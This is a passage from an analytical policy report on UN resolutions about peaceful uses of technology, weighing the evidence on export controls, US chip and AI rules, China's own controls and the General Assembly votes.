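According to SIPRI, many states and commentators see the resolutions as an attempt to discredit the widening American controls on exports to China. Some governments, which SIPRI does not name, said so more or less openly during the 2024 debate. They presented China's grievances about Western trade restrictions as the reason for the resolution. They also blamed military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian advances to strengthen its armed forces, for making multilateral controls harder to operate. The United States had been more guarded in 2022. It identified the resolution as China's and said the text would address "a problem that does not exist", but did not accuse China of seeking a benefit for itself.

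The argument is somewhat persuasive. The American controls on chips and quantum computers are aimed at China, and China would probably gain more than a poor country if governments relaxed them.

China answers that it is "the largest developing country" and therefore one of the victims. By that definition, its own losses count as harm to a developing country, so it has no hidden motive to explain. But China can then also cite its lost access to advanced chips as evidence for a claim that most listeners will assume is about much poorer countries.

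The resolutions' other supporters have grievances of their own, so China's motive is not enough to determine whether the restrictions harm other countries. American motives are open to question too. The United States officially justifies its chip controls on military grounds, but SIPRI notes that American officials have also spoken of using export controls and subsidies to stay ahead in key technologies.

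### Chips and AI models

The American case for restricting chips differs from the general argument about trust. The United States says that advanced chips could strengthen China's armed forces, and that military-civil fusion forces it to treat every export to China as a possible transfer to the defence industry. A Chinese hospital or university can do little to clear itself, because the suspicion is of the country's whole system. The claim that controls make trade possible is hard to defend for such buyers.

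Surveillance is a second reason for controls. In its 2022 submission, the United States warned of AI applications "to surveil populations" and called national export controls a critical way to keep technology from users who would abuse human rights. It also said that controls let governments consider wider foreign policy concerns. These arguments extend the case well beyond resolution 1540, which deals with weapons of mass destruction and does not require controls on surveillance. China counts human rights among the pretexts for restriction, and in October 2025 its foreign ministry objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" in dealing with new technologies.

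The third concern is biological. Italy's submission lists AI and synthetic biology among the technologies that could create new weapons threats or worsen existing ones. It adds that sensitive items increasingly cross borders in digital form, which officials struggle to intercept. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might reach its user as a file or an online service, with no shipment for customs to inspect. According to the United States, the regimes do not control information in the public domain, so they may not cover openly published models.

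The assistance described in the American, British and EU submissions is mainly in nuclear science, chemistry and medicine, and none of it includes chips or AI models. The United States supported China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, but the resolution did not relax any licence requirements.

### Changes in the reply since 2022

Governments were still making the main arguments in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists explanations of vote from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and a joint one from the EU, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Christine Nam, an adviser, gave New Zealand's statement on that year's draft, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade as *United Nations General Assembly*. She said New Zealand had seen no evidence that removing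 the regimes would help sustainable development, though the draft did not ask for their removal. She also rejected the draft's claims about undue restrictions and unlawful coercive measures. In 2022 New Zealand had acknowledged that developing countries might have concerns about access and had suggested considering wider membership of the regimes, but Nam's statement repeated neither point.

The regimes' representatives became more conciliatory as governments became blunter. SIPRI reports that Argentina and Brazil, as recent chairs of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, spoke of the "need to balance" security with the possible effects on countries' technological and industrial development. The United States had dismissed the idea of a balance two years earlier.

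Western governments have also diverged on development. In its 2022 submission, Britain presented strong controls as a foundation for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and New Zealand still endorsed the goals in 2024. The United States rejected all references to the goals in its *Explanation of vote* on other disarmament resolutions at the 2025 session. It is too early to say whether the fourth resolution has changed the Western reply again. Wan and Cao's report from the day after the vote gives only China's reaction.

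## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

China has not named a laboratory that went without equipment because of the restrictions, and Western governments have not shown that there were none. Submissions from other states, the scope of particular rules and the voting record provide some of the missing evidence.

### Denials of peaceful technology

Cuba, in its reply in the United Nations collection, gives the kind of detail that China left out. It says that in 2020 it could not obtain 32 pieces of equipment and supplies for making or testing its candidate COVID-19 vaccines. These included purification equipment, filtration tanks, reagents, potassium chloride solution and thimerosal, a vaccine preservative. Cuba says that Sartorius and Merck of Germany, Cytiva and other regular suppliers stopped their shipments that year because the United States had tightened its embargo.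 It adds that the embargo blocks technology from third countries if more than 10 per cent of the inputs are American.

This account names suppliers, a year and a project, so a researcher could check it with the companies, but it is still one government's version. Cuba puts the cost to its health sector at $198.3 million between April and December 2020 but does not explain how it reached that figure. Cuba authorised its own vaccine, Abdala, in July 2021, so the missing supplies did not stop the work, although they may have delayed it, and even a few weeks' delay matters in a pandemic.

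Cuba blames the embargo throughout. None of the Australia Group's lists includes a salt solution or a preservative. They do include some filtration equipment, but Cuba does not say that any government refused a licence because the equipment was listed.

A second Cuban example poses a bigger problem for the Western argument about trust. Cuba says the International Atomic Energy Agency struggles to buy scientific equipment for projects the agency has approved in Cuba, because American companies cannot sell the equipment, so it has to buy from more distant suppliers at higher prices. These sales fail even though an international body has already examined the projects. Cuba also says the embargo has hindered its purchases of verification equipment, which would help it show that it uses dual-use goods peacefully.

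Syria's list is longer and mostly medical. It includes spare parts for radiotherapy machines and for cyclotrons, the accelerators that make radioactive drugs; cobalt-60 for treating cancer and sterilising instruments; iridium-192 for cervical tumours; and radiation detectors. Syria gives no suppliers, dates or refused orders. An exporter might hesitate to supply cobalt-60 because it can go into a dirty bomb, and because investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had already concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons.

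The most useful part of Syria's reply is its claim that aid agencies could not use the sanctions exemptions for humanitarian goods because banks would not take the risk and insurers, shipping companies and suppliers were reluctant to deal with the country. The low denial rates that Western governments cite would not reflect such cases.

Other developing countries complain in more general terms. Malaysia asks for an end to discriminatory restrictions and Nicaragua for an end to sanctions, but neither names an item that was refused. Egypt calls the export control regimes closed and opaque, but its most concrete complaint is that requests for nuclear technology have outgrown the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget for meeting them.

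Kenya's reply, which is almost entirely about nuclear technology, reports no denial. It says Africa has "benefited immensely" from peaceful nuclear applications and that the remaining obstacles are largely institutional. Kenya wants national plans for using the technology, long-term finance, capable regulators and better coordination between African bodies and the agency. It also says export controls support peaceful nuclear cooperation.

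Kenya's silence about denials is weak evidence that none occurred, because a foreign ministry may never hear about a university whose supplier stopped answering its emails. But if refusals were as common as Pakistan says, more governments would probably have given examples when the UN asked for them.

At least one developing country has probably lost access to peaceful technology because of sanctions. It is unproven that regime licensing has done the same on any significant scale. Researchers could test this by surveying laboratories. They would follow orders for controlled equipment from the first enquiry and record whether any failed because the price was too high, the supplier didn't reply, a bank refused the payment or a licence was rejected. They could then compare similar laboratories in countries with and without sanctions.

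Syria already offers a partial test, because the United States and the European Union lifted most of their economic sanctions on it in 2025, after the Assad government fell. If Syrian hospitals can now buy radiotherapy parts, the sanctions were probably the main obstacle. Otherwise, poverty or banks' continued caution may matter more.

Switzerland, which says it knows of no undue restrictions, suggests that governments take individual complaints to the World Trade Organization. China filed one in December 2022 over the American chip controls. But the United States maintains that a trade body cannot review its national security decisions, so a ruling might change little.

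### Whom the rules reach

The United States began requiring licences for AI chip exports to China in October 2022. A year later the Commerce Department extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them. The wider rule covered Egypt, Pakistan and some very poor countries under American arms embargoes, such as Somalia and South Sudan, but it did not cover most of Africa or Latin America.

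For a few months in 2025 the United States planned to extend chip licensing to almost the whole world, under the AI diffusion rule that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January. The rule exempted 18 allies from most of its limits and capped the computing power that most other countries could buy. The caps would have applied to rich countries such as Switzerland as well as poorer ones such as Ghana. They mattered mainly to governments and companies planning large data centres, because orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips, a number that few university laboratories buy, needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap.

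The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The episode supports China's claim that a contest between two powers can produce restrictions on everyone else. It does not show that the rule harmed poor countries, except perhaps by leading investors to postpone projects while they waited for the outcome.

American restrictions on biology vary in the same way. In January 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China and some other countries certain advanced flow cytometers, which measure and sort cells, and mass spectrometers, which identify molecules. The department was concerned that data from these machines could help train biological AI models. The rule covers expensive, top-of-the-range instruments, so it would not affect a laboratory that wants a basic fermenter.

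In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. These databases hold genetic and health records that researchers must apply to use. A geneticist in Kenya can still apply, but one in Cuba is excluded however harmless the project and, as with the chip controls on China, has no way to earn trust.

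AI companies restrict access by location and by subject. Several American companies do not offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred firms anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from regions it does not serve. Limits on biology usually apply to users in every country, as did the filters Anthropic added to its strongest model of the time in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons. A virologist in Nairobi would be refused the same help as one in Boston, though the one in Boston may get an exemption more easily if the company knows their institution better.

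Cuba described a similar problem before chatbots were widely used. It says the embargo leads websites to block Cuban internet addresses, which cuts its chemical industry off from technical forums, data downloads and online classes. Export statistics don't measure this kind of loss either.

The rules that China complains about most therefore do not apply to most developing countries. The exceptions are countries under sanctions or arms embargoes and countries that Washington regards as possible routes to China. The effect on these countries may be serious, and buyers there may need a licence even if their government has done nothing wrong. The United States could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing the number of applications and refusals and the waiting times for each destination, with separate figures for the chip rules and the regime lists.

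### China's own controls

China told the UN in 2022 that export controls should not become "an ideological and geopolitical tool" and that states should abolish excessive restrictions. It also accepts that each state may control its own exports, so having controls does not make China inconsistent, but how it uses them could.

China's rules on human genetic data are strict, but they apply to all foreign organisations, whereas the American health database rule singles out a handful of rivals. Under regulations in force since 2019, foreign organisations may not collect human genetic material in China or take it abroad themselves. They must work with a Chinese partner and satisfy the authorities, who can review the transfer of genetic data on security grounds. A researcher from a poor country therefore faces the same barriers as an American one.

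China's position is weaker on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In its 2022 reply, the Philippines said that exporters must regulate the trade on "a predictable and apolitical basis" and must not use it as a geopolitical bargaining chip. It did not name China, the dominant producer. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require licences for seven of these metals. That October it announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if they contained even tiny amounts of its rare earths, but it suspended the measure for a year after talks with Washington. China had objected to other governments applying their national laws abroad, and Cuba's complaint about the 10 per cent threshold concerns the same practice.

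China's position on membership also contains a tension. It wants the regimes to admit more states, but for years it has opposed India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, saying that India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That criterion is respectable, but applying it still means a member is deciding who is eligible.

China's newest controls concern AI. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reports that on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Western governments defend their own controls in similar terms.

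The draft leaves open the channels poorer countries are most likely to use. It does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A developer in Uganda could still download a published Chinese model or pay to use one online, but a ministry that wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted model in its own data centre might have to wait for Beijing's permission. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

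China's best evidence of good faith is its companies' open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers in poor countries use them. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built its Sunflower models for Uganda's languages on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek, another Chinese model, at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing services, so it had little reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success.

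These releases are a real transfer of technology, and China cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. They were also commercial decisions, and the companies may keep their next models to themselves. An open model still needs chips and electricity, and larger models need a lot of both.

China's record is therefore mixed. It has been more generous than its rivals with published models, but no better than them with goods where it has the stronger position. The final AI list will be better evidence than the draft. If China refuses licences mainly to countries with which it has political disputes, it will be doing what it accuses the West of doing. Outsiders could judge this only if China published its refusals by destination. If Western governments published theirs, China might reasonably be asked to do the same.

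### How countries have voted

Support for the peaceful-uses resolutions in the 193-member Assembly grew considerably between the first and the third, as the table shows. The table also includes the November 2026 committee vote on Russia's draft about AI governance.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First peaceful-uses resolution, December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
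| Third peaceful-uses resolution, December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |
| Russian draft on AI governance, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

Both sides could claim some success from the 2021 United Nations vote. China's resolution passed because abstentions do not count in the result. Britain could still tell the UN that a majority of countries had voted against or abstained, since the UN record shows that 85 of the 163 that took part had done so. Norway went slightly further and wrote that a majority of member states had not been able to support the text, which is true only if the 30 that did not vote are included. In 2024, 105 states voted in favour, a majority of the whole membership, so neither argument applied any longer.

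Opposition, however, stood at 53 both times. Support rose by 27, while abstentions fell by eight and the number of states that did not vote fell by 19. These are net figures, and states moved in both directions, but they suggest that China gained more from higher turnout than from winning over its critics. The milder wording of the 2024 text may also have helped.

Some large developing countries came to vote differently from one another. Brazil abstained at first and later voted in favour. Argentina also abstained at first, but later voted against under President Javier Milei, who had brought its foreign policy much closer to that of the United States. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a shared interest in the regimes did not decide their votes. India abstained in 2024.

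A vote in favour is also a poor measure of what a government thinks about export controls. The resolution is not binding, a government gives up nothing by supporting it, and much of its content is uncontroversial. Kazakhstan sponsored the first one, but its submission the following year proposed an international agency for biological safety and did not complain about export controls. Malaysia wants discriminatory restrictions removed but also says that looser controls on dual-use components have contributed to the spread of weapons. Mexico, which has joined three of the regimes, says they make trade more secure and transparent.

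Developing countries, then, mostly support the general claim to peaceful technology, and fewer share China's criticism of the regimes. Separate votes on the paragraphs about undue restrictions and unilateral coercive measures would show how many. Wan and Cao report that the foreign ministry said the fourth resolution had "again" passed with a high vote, and took this as proof that the abuse of export controls is unpopular. The ministry gave no figures, and even a larger majority would not prove its claim, for the same reasons.

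The AI vote shows that such a majority can shrink quickly when the text and sponsor change. Russia's draft received 79 votes, 26 fewer than China's resolution in 2024, and almost twice as many states abstained. The comparison is loose because the Russian draft dealt with the UN's role in AI governance and came before a different committee. Many of the objections were about procedure. EconoTimes reports that Ireland, speaking for the European Union, accused Russia of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had taken place there. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Paraguay, a developing country, voted against the draft.

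Mexico voted in favour but asked the sponsors to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating the technology and writing its rules. On the same day the committee approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to three, so developing countries could still vote together.

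Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to take a meaningful part in the second global dialogue on AI governance. China and Pakistan both demand that developing countries have a seat in the negotiations, but a seat is of limited use to a government that cannot afford to send anyone.
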